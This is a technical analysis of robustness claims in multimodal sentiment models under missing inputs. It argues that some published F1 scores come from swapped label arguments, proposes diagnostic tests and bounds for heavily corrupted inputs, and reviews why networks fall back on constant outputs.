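Some of the 2024 F1 scores match the formula for a single class's F1 rather than weighted F1. On SIMS without text, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.37% and an F1 of 81.91% for both LNLN and ALMT. A model that always answers "negative" would get that accuracy, but its weighted F1 should be 56.82%. The reported F1 equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of negative examples. This is the F1 of the negative class before it is multiplied by p. LNLN's F1 scores on MOSEI without text follow the same pattern. They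 are 77.19% and 83.06%, but a model that always gives one answer should get 48.51% and 58.99%.

A model that always gives the same answer would earn these scores if the evaluation code swapped the true labels and the predictions. The standard Python function, scikit-learn's *f1_score*, takes the true labels first and the predictions second. Swapping them exchanges precision and recall, which doesn't change the F1 of each class because the formula treats the two alike. But it does change the weights. Weighted F1 normally weights each class by its share of the true labels, as the documentation of PyTorch's *f1_score* explains. After a swap, the weights come from the predictions, so the one class the model predicts has a weight of 1, and its F1 becomes the whole score.

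An earlier example of this mistake is in the code released with *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (Tsai and Bai, 2020), which passes the predictions first and the true labels second when it computes weighted F1 on MOSI and MOSEI. LNLN's evaluation appears to do the same, though this is inferred from the arithmetic.

ALMT's MOSEI scores count against the rival explanation that the tables report F1 for a single class, although that would also give 81.91% on SIMS. In each of the three tests without text, ALMT has a negative/positive accuracy of 54.28% and an F1 of 69.52%. Two runs that always answered "positive" and one that always answered "negative" would have an average accuracy of (62.85 + 62.85 + 37.15) / 3, or 54.28%. With the swap, their F1 scores would be 77.19%, 77.19% and 54.17%, which average 69.52%. If the tables reported F1 for the positive class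 alone, the third run would score 0 and the average would be 51.46%.

Li and colleagues report the correct weighted F1 of 42.31% for LNLN when it calls every MOSI clip negative, so the fault doesn't lie in LNLN itself. Their figures for MISA look suspicious, though. With only audio and video left, MISA's accuracy on MOSI is 45.5% and its F1 is 59.2%. A correct weighted F1 could not be so far above accuracy when the two classes are this similar in size.

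The swap makes LNLN look far more robust on SIMS than it is. The other scores fall steeply as more of the input disappears:

| LNLN on SIMS | F1 | Accuracy, two classes | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0 | 79.89 | 75.93 | 0.570 |
| r = 0.5 | 78.77 | 72.72 | 0.412 |
| r = 0.8 | 80.23 | 69.58 | 0.183 |

The F1 is higher at r = 0.8 than on complete clips. A model that always output "negative" would score even higher, at 81.91%. It would also beat LNLN's average over all missing rates, 79.43%, which Zhang and colleagues present as a relative improvement of 9.17% over ALMT.

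The swap affects comparisons with the other six models more, because those models' scores match the correct formula. On MOSEI at r = 0.9, LNLN and Self-MM have nearly the same negative/non-negative accuracy (71.51% and 71.24%), but LNLN's F1 is 77.52% and Self-MM's is 59.72%. The swap could also explain why LNLN's F1 on MOSI hardly changed when the model was trained without corrupted data, even though the matching accuracy fell from 72.55% to 70.62%.

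### Tests on the predictions themselves

Anyone who has a model's output for each clip can check directly whether it is always the same. It is harder to tell useful variation from noise. The next table compares two imaginary models on the non-neutral MOSI clips. Neither model uses its input. One always outputs "negative", and the other flips a fair coin for each clip.

| Measure | Always negative | Coin flip (expected) |
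| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| Macro-F1 | 36.6% | 49.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Entropy of predicted classes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Correlation with the labels | undefined | 0 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers across classes. If a share q of its predictions falls in a class, that class contributes −q log₂ q, and the entropy is the sum over all classes. It is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 2.8 bits when it uses seven classes equally. A model that picks one of two classes 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits. But entropy doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a coin flip has the maximum entropy for two classes. LNLN's more varied answers at r = 0.9 would raise its entropy whether or not they were related to the clips.

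A confusion matrix includes the true labels, so it can reveal a model whose answers vary at random as well as one that always gives the same answer. Comparing the rows as percentages shows whether the model's answers depend on the true class. If a model labels 60% of the truly negative clips "negative" and 40% "weakly negative", and does the same with the truly positive clips, its answers carry no information about the true class. TETFN and TFR-Net, which seemed to choose at random between two classes in the 2024 matrices, should show rows like these if that description is right. The matrix doesn't show differences between outputs that round to the same class, and the row for a class with few clips can look distinctive by chance.

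Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls. With K classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 1/K, however common that answer is. This makes such a model harder to mistake for a good one. On MOSEI, always answering "non-negative" gets 50% balanced accuracy, compared with 71% ordinary accuracy. Random guessing also scores 1/K, so balanced accuracy does not distinguish it from a constant answer. Balanced accuracy is also less stable than ordinary accuracy when a class is small, because a few clips can change that class's recall a lot.

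Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, also removes the advantage of always predicting a common class. But it gives higher scores to varied answers, even random ones. In the table above, flipping a coin scores 13 points higher than always giving the same answer. An improvement in macro-F1 at high missing rates could therefore mean only that a model has started guessing.

The variance of the raw outputs, measured before rounding hides small differences, shows whether the model's answers change from clip to clip. A variance of exactly zero means the model gives every clip the same answer. A small variance is harder to interpret, since a model may compress its outputs into a narrow band and still order the clips correctly. A large variance may be noise.

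Correlation tests whether the model's outputs put the clips in the right order. If the outputs were unrelated to the labels, the correlation on n clips would typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.04 on MOSI and 0.015 on MOSEI. Self-MM's 0.197 on MOSI at r = 0.9 is well outside the range expected by chance, while LNLN's 0.005 on SIMS without text is well inside it. Correlation doesn't detect outputs that are too high or too low overall, as GMD's scores show. It can also mislead when the outputs are almost identical, because it rescales them and can magnify tiny numerical fluctuations. It is best read together with the variance, with both computed from the same saved version of the model.

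A constant baseline gives the best fixed answer for every input and is listed in the results table like another model. The best answer depends on the score: the most common class for accuracy, the median label for mean absolute error, and the mean label for squared error. The experimenter should choose it on the training data. For two-class accuracy on MOSI, that gives "positive", which gets only 42.23% on the non-neutral test clips. Always answering "negative" would get 57.77%, but choosing that answer would require seeing the test labels. Scoring at or below the baseline doesn't prove that a model ignores its input, since the model may be right about different clips.

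Shuffling the labels is a more direct test of whether the input matters. The experimenter gives the model each clip's corrupted input but scores the output against the label of another clip, chosen at random. If the scores stay the same, the outputs held no information about the correct labels that those scores could detect. The expected accuracy after shuffling is calculated by multiplying each class's share of the predictions by its share of the true labels, then adding the results. For example, 57.77% of the non-neutral MOSI clips are negative, so a model that answers "negative" 95% of the time would get 0.95 × 57.77 + 0.05 × 42.23, or 57.0%. If its accuracy with the correct labels were 58%, that would be a very small gain over shuffling.

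Modalities can also be shuffled one at a time. Swapping only the audio between clips, for example, shows how much a model relies on the voice. This could test whether LNLN scores nearly the same without audio as without video because it relies on text. But the mixed clips are unnatural, and a model may do worse on a cheerful voice over an angry face even if it made little use of the voice in the original clips.

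Shuffling also doesn't show whether a model responds to what the speaker says or only to the length of the clip or the amount of input that survives. If longer clips tend to be more negative, a model that responds only to length would make predictions that correlate with the labels, and a shuffling test would count that correlation as use of the input. Exchanging inputs only between clips of similar length and with similar numbers of placeholders would prevent this error.

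### Whether two models agree beyond chance

All of these tests cover one model at a time. Showing that different models converge on the same output requires comparing their answers clip by clip, and raw agreement exaggerates the convergence.

Suppose two models each label 95% of clips "negative" and the other 5% "positive", independently of one another. Both output "negative" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, and both output "positive" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. They therefore agree 90.5% of the time, even though one model's output doesn't help predict the other's.

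Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from the models' overall class frequencies, then

kappa = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o and e are both 0.905, so kappa is 0. If the models choose "positive" for exactly the same clips, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. If they never choose it for the same clip, agreement is 90% and kappa is −0.05. Raw agreement therefore differs by only ten percentage points between complete overlap in their "positive" answers and no overlap.

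Kappa is undefined when both models always give the same single answer, because observed agreement (o) and expected agreement (e) are then both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. This is appropriate in one respect, since the models have no exceptions to compare and we can't tell from their answers whether they reached the default for the same reason. Their shared default is still worth reporting, along with the 100% raw agreement. If each model is constant but their answers differ, o and e are both 0, so kappa is 0.

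Error consistency is a related measure that compares which clips the models get right. It applies the same formula to whether each answer is correct, and calculates the expected agreement from the two accuracies. This removes the agreement that two models with those accuracies would show by chance, but not the agreement caused by a shared preference for one class. On the non-neutral MOSI clips, the two independent models above each have an accuracy of 57.0%. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 51.0% of clips, but the actual figure is 90.5%. Their error consistency is therefore (0.905 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or 0.81.

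The error consistency of 0.81 here comes entirely from the models' shared default answer, though a value that high would normally suggest that two models find the same clips difficult for similar reasons. Two models that always gave the same single answer would have an error consistency of 1, while kappa between their predictions would be undefined. When models predict a few classes most of the time, kappa between their predictions is the safer measure. Two models that both read the surviving words correctly will also agree beyond chance, but mostly because their answers follow the labels, so it helps to compute kappa separately within each true class. Any agreement that remains points to something else they share, such as a common response to particular words or to the placeholders.

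## How much a heavily corrupted input can still tell

When a model gives nearly every heavily corrupted clip the same answer, it may be failing to use the information that survives, or too little may survive to change the answer. Even an ideal predictor, which makes the best possible use of the remaining input, gives answers that move towards a constant as information disappears, and there is a mathematical limit on how much those answers can vary.

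### The best answer for inputs that look alike

Suppose erasure leaves only placeholders in four clips, whose labels are −2, 0, +1 and +3. No model can tell these clips apart, so every model must give all four the same prediction. The mean of the labels, +0.5, minimizes the average squared error, which is then 3.25. Predicting any other number c increases that error by (c − 0.5)².

The same argument applies to every group of clips with identical surviving input. The best prediction for a group is its mean label, known as the conditional mean. If the input still carries a lot of information, these means differ widely from group to group. If it carries none, every group has the same mean as the whole dataset, and the best predictor is a constant. (Models trained on absolute error aim for the median instead, which weak evidence may not move at all.)

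Different architectures can therefore converge simply because each predicts close to the conditional mean. Each kind of input has only one conditional mean, so models that are close to it are also close to each other. If the average squared errors of two models exceed the minimum by e₁ and e₂, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most 2(e₁ + e₂). For two models that are each 0.02 above the minimum, this bound is 0.08, which corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 0.28 on MOSI's scale of −3 to 3.

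### A bound from mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the corrupted input reveals about the label. The bound on the ideal predictor uses these quantities:

- Y is the label, which lies between a and b, and X is the corrupted input.
- m is the mean of all labels, and m(x) is the mean label of clips whose corrupted input is x.
- T(x) is the total variation distance between the labels of those clips and the label prior. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of labels.
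- D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first distribution from the second. It is the average, over the labels of those clips, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
- I is the mutual information, the average of D(x) over all inputs. Its unit here is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

Turning the label prior into the distribution for input x means moving a share T(x) of the probability, and none of it can move further than b − a. The mean therefore shifts by at most

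|m(x) − m| ≤ (b − a) T(x)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the distance T(x):

T(x)² ≤ D(x) / 2

Squaring the first inequality and substituting the second gives

(m(x) − m)² ≤ (b − a)² D(x) / 2

Averaging over all inputs turns the left side into the variance of the ideal predictions, and D(x) into I:

variance of m(X) ≤ (b − a)² I / 2

On the MOSI scale, b − a is 6, so the variance of the ideal predictions is at most 18 times the mutual information. If 0.01 nats remain, their standard deviation is at most 0.42. If 0.001 nats remain, it is at most 0.13, so most clips get almost the same prediction.

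The bound is loose when the input retains much information about the label. Suppose the labels are the seven whole numbers from −3 to +3, all equally common, and the input determines the label exactly. The mutual information is then ln 7, or 1.95 nats, so the bound allows a variance of 35, although the true variance is 4. The bound is nearly exact only when the evidence is weak and the labels are at the two ends of the scale.

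Ideal predictions must be close together when the input carries little information, but they can also be close for other reasons. For example, a raised voice might show that a speaker feels strongly without showing whether the feeling is good or bad. If scores of +2 and −2 are equally likely, the conditional mean is 0, the same as for a speaker who feels nothing.

### Shrinkage under noise

A Gaussian example shows how the ideal answer changes as noise grows. Suppose labels follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and a model sees a reading x that equals the label plus independent normal noise with variance s. The conditional mean is

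μ + v / (v + s) × (x − μ)

The fraction v / (v + s) is the weight on the reading. As the noise grows, this weight shrinks and the prediction approaches μ. The next table uses μ = 0 and v = 2.5.

| Noise variance | Weight on the reading | Prediction for a reading of −2 | Standard deviation of predictions | Correlation with the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | −1.67 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
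| 2.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 22.5 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The last row has about the same correlation as the sentiment models on MOSI at r = 0.9. With so little information, an ideal predictor's answers would vary only a fifth as much as the labels, and about 89% of them would round to zero. A confusion matrix with almost everything in one column therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to use the information in its input. But the position of that column matters. The ideal predictor's answers would fall mostly in the neutral column, whereas Self-MM's fell in the weakly negative one.

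### When erasure removes the clues

Random erasure differs from this kind of noise because it leaves some clips with an intact clue and others with none. Suppose each clip contains two words that each reveal the sentiment, and erasure removes each word independently with probability r. Both words are erased with probability r², so at least one survives with probability 1 − r², which is 75% at r = 0.5 and 19% at r = 0.9. At r = 0.9, an ideal predictor would therefore be certain about 19% of clips and give its default answer for the other 81%.

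If the default were "negative", this predictor would score 65.8% on the non-neutral MOSI clips. That is only eight points more than the 57.8% a model would score by ignoring its input, even though the predictor detects every surviving clue.

The result depends on how redundant a clip's words are. If four words each reveal the sentiment, the chance that at least one survives at r = 0.9 is 34%, compared with 10% for a single word. If two words reveal the sentiment only in combination, both must survive, and the chance falls to (1 − r)², or 1%. The reviewer's phrase "not enough depth to be interesting" is an example. When "interesting" survives alone, it suggests the opposite of what the reviewer meant, so an ideal predictor would give it less weight at high missing rates than on complete clips.

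The example also illustrates the information bound under erasure. If the labels are −1 and +1 and equally common, then at r = 0.9 the mutual information is 19% of ln 2, or 0.13 nats, and the bound allows a variance of up to 0.26. The actual variance is 0.19, all of it from clips with a surviving clue. A test of whether a model still uses its input could look at those clips separately instead of averaging them with clips that have lost every clue.

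### Weak evidence and unbalanced classes

When a model outputs only the most likely class, the output can hide useful evidence. On MOSEI, 71% of test clips are non-negative, so the prior odds against "negative" are about 2.45 to 1. Evidence from a clip changes the answer only if it favours "negative" by a factor of more than about 2.45.

Suppose a tone of voice survives in 60% of negative clips and 30% of non-negative ones. Hearing it doubles the odds of "negative", which raises the probability from 29% to 45%. Not hearing it lowers the probability to 19%. Both figures are below 50%, so the best answer is "non-negative" either way, and accuracy is 71.0%, the same as without the cue. The probabilities still rank the clips better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.65. If the two classes were equally common, the same cue would raise accuracy from 50% to 65%.

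The sentiment models output a score instead of a probability, but keeping only its sign can hide evidence in the same way, as it did for GMD on MOSEI.

### What trained models recover from MOSI

Nobody has directly measured the best performance attainable on these datasets. A trained model's score is a lower bound, but how much higher a better model could score is unknown. The erasure example does allow a rough comparison.

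Suppose each clip has exactly one clue, which is lost with probability r. If the clue survives, the model answers as it would for the complete clip. Otherwise, it gives the mean. The correlation between its answers and the labels should then be the correlation on complete clips times √(1 − r). If each clip has two clues and either is enough, the factor is √(1 − r²). MISA and LNLN both have a correlation of about 0.78 on complete MOSI clips. The table compares the correlations these formulas predict with those Zhang and colleagues measured.

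| Missing rate | One clue | Two clues | MISA | LNLN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.23 | about 0.20 |

Both models come fairly close to the one-clue column. Either a typical clip has little redundancy and the models use most of what remains, or clips have more redundancy and the models leave much of it unused. The measured correlations fit both explanations. Human ratings of the same surviving fragments could help decide between them by showing whether a better reader can get more out of one or two words.

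At r = 0.7, LNLN sorts 27.8% of clips into the right one of seven classes, against 21.1% for MISA, but their correlations are almost equal (0.383 and 0.381). LNLN's mean absolute error is slightly lower, at 1.219 against 1.257. LNLN seems to place its answers better on the scale without ordering the clips any better.

### What repair can add

LNLN is designed to repair its input before making a prediction. One small Transformer estimates how complete the text is, and another generates a substitute for what is missing.

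To make the substitute resemble real text features, Zhang and colleagues train the generator against a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two apart. At r = 0.9, the substitute should make up about nine tenths of the repaired text features. They also train a separate reconstructor, with a squared-error loss, to rebuild the erased features of all three modalities.

None of these steps can add information about the clip. The substitute depends only on the surviving audio and video, and no computation on an input can increase its mutual information with the label (the data processing inequality). Repair can still make the remaining information easier for the rest of the network to use. But at r = 0.9 the audio and video have lost 90% of their content too. When a reconstructor trained on squared error can't recover what was erased, its best guess is the average feature, so its output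 moves towards a constant, as the sentiment predictor's does.

The completeness estimate measures only how much text survives, so "boring" and "the" count equally. It can indicate how cautious the network's answer should be, but not whether the answer should lean positive or negative.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the repaired text features and found that their distribution resembles that of the complete text features as long as some input remains. They take this as evidence that the generator's output is more than a guess. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the discriminator trains the generator to produce typical text features, whether or not they match the clip.

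Removing parts of LNLN gives a more direct measure of what they contribute. The scores below are averages over the ten missing rates.

| Version of LNLN | MOSI, seven classes | MOSI, correlation | SIMS, five classes | SIMS, correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete model | 34.26 | 0.527 | 34.64 | 0.397 |
| No text correction | 33.94 | 0.522 | 33.96 | 0.386 |
| No reconstructor | 33.94 | 0.518 | 34.02 | 0.351 |
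| Neither of these | 29.54 | 0.478 | 33.81 | 0.376 |
| Simple concatenation as fusion | 33.22 | 0.504 | 34.87 | 0.245 |
| No corrupted clips in training | 30.11 | 0.486 | 33.48 | 0.360 |

Removing either repair module alone lowers LNLN's accuracy on MOSI by 0.3 points, well within the typical variation between its runs (a standard deviation of 1.2). Removing both lowers it by 4.7 points, so each module seems able to compensate for the loss of the other. Training only on complete clips, with every module in place, lowers accuracy by nearly as much. Training on corrupted clips gives a network a chance to learn how much to rely on them, as shrinkage requires.

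On SIMS, the version with simple concatenation has the best five-class accuracy, but its answers have by far the lowest correlation with the labels. Choosing between versions on accuracy alone would therefore be misleading here.

### Comparing newer models

Papers on several newer models report better results than LNLN. *Proxy-Driven Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Data* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces P-RMF, which represents each modality as a Gaussian distribution and gives less weight to uncertain ones. *Evaluation Before Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProMMA, which first estimates whether a missing modality is worth generating. It learns to predict how much losing that modality would change a pre-trained model's answer. *Rethinking Modality Reliability in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Observations* (Meng, Pang and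 colleagues, 2026) presents MRCF, which scores the reliability of each modality in each clip and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

These papers and *Senti-iFusion* all report results by missing rate, but the rates don't mean the same thing.

| Model | Meaning of the missing rate | Corruption in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LNLN | share of each sequence erased | a mixture of rates |
| P-RMF | share of each sequence erased | a mixture of rates, on half of the clips in each pass |
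| Senti-iFusion | share of clips that lose whole modalities, with extra erasure in the rest | same pattern as in the test |
| ProMMA | structured removal of modalities, at 30% in the main results | follows an earlier model, MPLMM |
| MRCF | share of each sequence erased | same rate as in the test |

MRCF has the best averages over the ten rates on MOSI, with a correlation of 0.552 against 0.527 for LNLN. But Meng and colleagues trained a separate MRCF model for each rate, so each model was fitted to the amount of corruption it was tested on. They say they did the same for LNLN and P-RMF, yet the figures they list for those models are identical to the originally published ones, which came from training on a mixture of rates. The improvement in the average could also come entirely from lightly corrupted clips. Training a separate model for each rate is a reasonable way to estimate attainable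 performance, since a predictor should weight the same word differently at r = 0.1 and r = 0.9.

The meaning of the missing rate matters even more for ProMMA. On MOSI it reaches 74.5% accuracy with only audio available, while the strongest earlier model in the comparison reaches 62.7%. Chen and colleagues ran this test at a missing rate of 30%. If that means only 30% of clips lost their text, most of the accuracy would come from clips that still had it. A model that got 81.5% of the intact clips right and answered "negative" for all the others, which would be correct for 57.8% of them, would score 0.7 × 81.5 + 0.3 × 57.8, or 74.4%. ProMMA's result would then be compatible with giving the same answer for every clip without text.

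Chen and colleagues report that at rates of 70% to 90%, ProMMA's scores drop sharply on MOSI but less on MOSEI and SIMS. They attribute this to the small number of clips in MOSI and the richer visual features in SIMS. They also claim a clear advantage in "extreme missing scenarios", but their main comparison uses a rate of 30%, which doesn't test that claim.

F1 scores are no safer to compare. On SIMS with only video, ProMMA has an accuracy of 72.4% and an F1 of 78.7%. Given that test set's class balance, a correct weighted F1 could exceed this accuracy by at most about a point. Senti-iFusion has a smaller discrepancy on MOSI without text, with an accuracy of 59.3% and an F1 of 61.8%. As with LNLN, such scores may rise when a model favours one class. Zhu and colleagues noticed that LNLN's F1 on SIMS rises with the missing rate and interpreted this as lazy behaviour. They may be right, but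 without the apparent error in how LNLN's F1 was computed, favouring one class would have lowered the score.

MRCF's most surprising result is also an F1 score. With only audio and video, it reaches 84.5% on MOSI, barely below its 86.8% on complete clips. P-RMF gets 73.1% in the same test, about the same as the 73.2% that a constant "negative" answer would get under the faulty formula. Without text, none of the eight models in the 2024 comparison had predictions that correlated above 0.171 with the MOSI labels. MRCF's audio features may be better, and might capture some of the spoken words, but the comparison with P-RMF lists only F1 for this test. Accuracy and correlation would show whether MRCF really performs this well without text.

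### Varied answers and informed answers

Li and colleagues say that Senti-iFusion avoids collapse because it still gives varied answers at a missing rate of 0.9. But variation can also increase error. If a model always gives the mean label, adding random noise to its answers raises the average squared error by the variance of the noise. When the labels and the noise both have a variance of 2.5, the answers spread as widely as the labels do, but the average squared error doubles from 2.5 to 5.0.

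Senti-iFusion's results with only video make a good test case. LNLN answers "negative" for every non-neutral MOSI clip in this test, while Senti-iFusion's answers vary:

| MOSI, only video left | LNLN | Senti-iFusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-class accuracy | 57.77 | 57.62 |
| Two-class F1 | 42.31 | 57.36 |
| Seven-class accuracy | 21.14 | 18.66 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.3842 | 1.3837 |

Judged by F1 alone, Senti-iFusion is far ahead. The other scores show almost no benefit from its variety. Its answers do not seem to be random, though. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it called between about 40% and 60% of clips negative, and with shuffled labels such a model would get at most about 52% right. Senti-iFusion probably extracts a little information from the video, then varies its answers too much for that information to improve on a constant. An ideal predictor would keep the information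 and shrink the answers. (These figures come from a single run, so the difference from 52% could partly be luck.)

Knowing how much of the input is missing should help a model shrink its predictions, and Senti-iFusion estimates this well. On test clips, its estimates explain 79% to 89% of the variation in true completeness, depending on the modality. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the training loss for this estimate, seven-class accuracy on MOSI fell from 31.1% to 28.0%, but the mean absolute error hardly changed (1.155 to 1.158).

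P-RMF and MRCF use their reliability estimates to set weights that add up to 1 across the modalities. These weights can favor a better modality over a worse one, but they can't all fall when all three modalities are bad. In the Gaussian formula, by contrast, the default gets more weight as every reading gets noisier. P-RMF has another source of shrinkage, because its training pulls each clip's internal representation towards one standard distribution.

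MRCF learns reliability from a target that can be high even when a modality's prediction is constant. The target is e^(−d), where d is the distance between the modality's prediction from corrupted input and the model's prediction from the complete clip. Suppose the audio branch always predicts +0.2. If the complete prediction is +0.3, the branch's target reliability is 0.90, although its prediction does not depend on the audio. If the complete prediction is +2.4, the target is 0.11. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the target measures agreement and not real trustworthiness.

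They also found that removing the least reliable modality lowers F1 at low missing rates but slightly raises it at high ones. Extra input cannot make an ideal predictor worse, because the predictor can ignore it. So if the improvement at high missing rates is not due to chance, what remained of that modality was still misleading the trained model.

### A simple baseline

Special repair modules may not be necessary. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) reimplemented 19 multimodal methods and compared them on nine datasets, including MOSI, MOSEI and SIMS, using the same data splits and carefully tuning each method. Its baseline, SimBaMM, encodes each modality separately and combines the results in an ordinary Transformer. When a modality is missing, the Transformer leaves it out of the calculation, so the network doesn't have to learn how to interpret a placeholder.

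No method was likely to beat the one-token-per-modality version of SimBaMM by more than one percentage point across the datasets. The strongest competitor, Coupled Mamba, had a 30% probability of doing so.

Rheude and colleagues compared SimBaMM with three methods specialised for missing data. IMDer reconstructs missing modalities, MMP projects the available ones into their place, and ShaSpec aligns the modalities' distributions. On a medical dataset of 10,345 cases with laboratory values, chest X-rays and heart recordings, all four methods performed similarly across the missing rates. In a separate comparison on this dataset, IMDer took 203 seconds per pass through the training data and SimBaMM took 15.

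The researchers fixed in advance which modalities each training case would lack, so no method could learn from the complete version. IMDer's public code instead starts from a model trained on complete data. Such an advantage could make a specialised method look better than it would be in practice, where the missing data may never have existed.

The experiment removed whole modalities and covered one dataset, so it doesn't show how SimBaMM would handle sentiment clips at r = 0.9. The small differences between methods may mean that special designs add little, or that the dataset contains little for them to recover. SimBaMM's AUROC in the efficiency comparison was only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. If that is close to the best score the data allows, methods will get similar scores however they work.

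## Why networks fall back on a constant when inputs are unfamiliar

An ideal predictor gives a default answer when its input holds no useful information, but it is less obvious why a trained network should do the same. Many of the sentiment models were trained only on complete clips. That training doesn't directly determine what they output for a clip full of placeholders, so their answers could vary wildly from clip to clip. Experiments on other tasks suggest that networks often give outputs close to one particular constant when inputs are unfamiliar, though the results on MOSI only partly fit that explanation.

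### The optimal constant solution

The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if a model ignores its input. It depends on both the labels and the loss function. Suppose a training set has five clips labeled −2, −2, +1, +2 and +3.

| Training loss | Optimal constant | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | mean label | +0.4 |
| Absolute error | median label | +1 |
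| Cross-entropy | share of each class | 40% for −2, 20% for each of the others |

With absolute error, the best constant answer is the median, which has equally many labels on either side, because raising the answer slightly adds as much error for each label below it as it removes for each label above it. Squared error gives more weight to distant labels, so the two clips at −2 lower the best answer. Classifiers output a probability for each class and are usually trained with cross-entropy. A classifier that has to name one class would choose −2, the most common label. Models that learned from the same five clips could therefore have defaults on opposite sides of zero.

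### Image classifiers under noise

Image classifiers showed a similar fallback years before the work on sentiment. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) compared how human volunteers and three networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and bottle. A little random noise cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%, while the volunteers' accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. Under heavy noise, both networks answered "bottle" for nearly every picture.

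That answer was not the optimal constant solution. The categories the networks chose most often did not match the category frequencies in their training data, although Geirhos and colleagues remark that falling back on those frequencies would have been sensible.

In a follow-up study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that ResNet-152, a deeper network, also answered "bottle" under strong noise, but answered "dog" or "bird" under another distortion, phase noise. They obtained each answer by adding up the network's probabilities for all the training classes in a category. The training set, ImageNet, has over a hundred breeds of dog and only a few kinds of bottle, in classes of similar size, so a network that output the training frequencies would have answered "dog" every time.

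The 2018 experiments also distinguish the effect of unfamiliar noise from the effect of lost information. A network trained on images with uniform noise recognised such images better than the volunteers did, so enough information remained to recognise them. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

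### Evidence from eight datasets

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that outputs do approach the optimal constant solution. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data. Seven of the datasets contain images, and the differences include noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin lesions from patients in another country. The eighth contains Amazon reviews, with different reviewers in the test set. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small Transformer.

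Kang and colleagues trained their networks with cross-entropy, squared error or a Gaussian loss, for which a network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. They did not test absolute error, which Yu and colleagues used to train Self-MM.

Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its examples from training examples. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured the distance between each network's outputs and its optimal constant, using squared distance for squared error and Kullback–Leibler divergence for the other losses. For all three losses and both architectures, the outputs moved closer to the constant as the unfamiliarity score rose.

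The Gaussian models predicted a larger spread on unfamiliar images. The optimal constant requires this, because the labels of a whole dataset vary more than the plausible labels for one image. The larger spread is also evidence against the idea that the networks were simply producing smaller numbers.

The evidence for text is weaker. To make the test reviews more unfamiliar, Kang and colleagues kept only those the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant. The researchers also acknowledge a flaw in the unfamiliarity score. A test set from one narrow part of the training data would score high even though it contained nothing new, because a classifier could recognise it.

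These results are compatible with the "bottle" answers because Kang and colleagues compared whole probability distributions, while Geirhos and colleagues recorded only the top answer. A network's probabilities can move towards the training frequencies while the same wrong class still ranks highest for every image.

### How the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its features by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights respond strongly to some directions in the space of features and weakly to others. Kang and colleagues explain the fallback in five steps:

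1. Training features lie mostly in directions to which the weights respond, while unfamiliar features lie partly outside them.
2. Multiplying unfamiliar features by the weights therefore gives a smaller result.
3. The same thing happens at later layers, so less and less of the signal from the input remains.
4. The biases don't depend on the input, so they come to determine most of the output.
5. In a trained network, the output that the biases produce on their own is close to the optimal constant.

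Suppose each layer passes on the whole signal from a familiar clip but only 60% of the signal from an unfamiliar one. After five layers, about 8% of the unfamiliar signal is left. If familiar positive and negative clips contribute +2 and −2 to the output and the biases contribute +0.2, the model outputs +2.2 and −1.8. For unfamiliar clips, the contributions shrink to about +0.16 and −0.16, so the outputs become about +0.36 and +0.04.

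Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the weighted features became shorter as the distortion increased, and a smaller share of their length lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output closely matched the optimal constant. They found similar trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in small networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale features to a standard size.

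The fifth step depends on the biases. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) covers a classifier whose last layer has none. It assumes that the features of each training class have gathered around one point, a state called neural collapse. If training also keeps pulling the weights towards zero, the features of unfamiliar classes eventually shrink to zero. Without biases, the classifier then gives every class the same probability, however common each class was in training.

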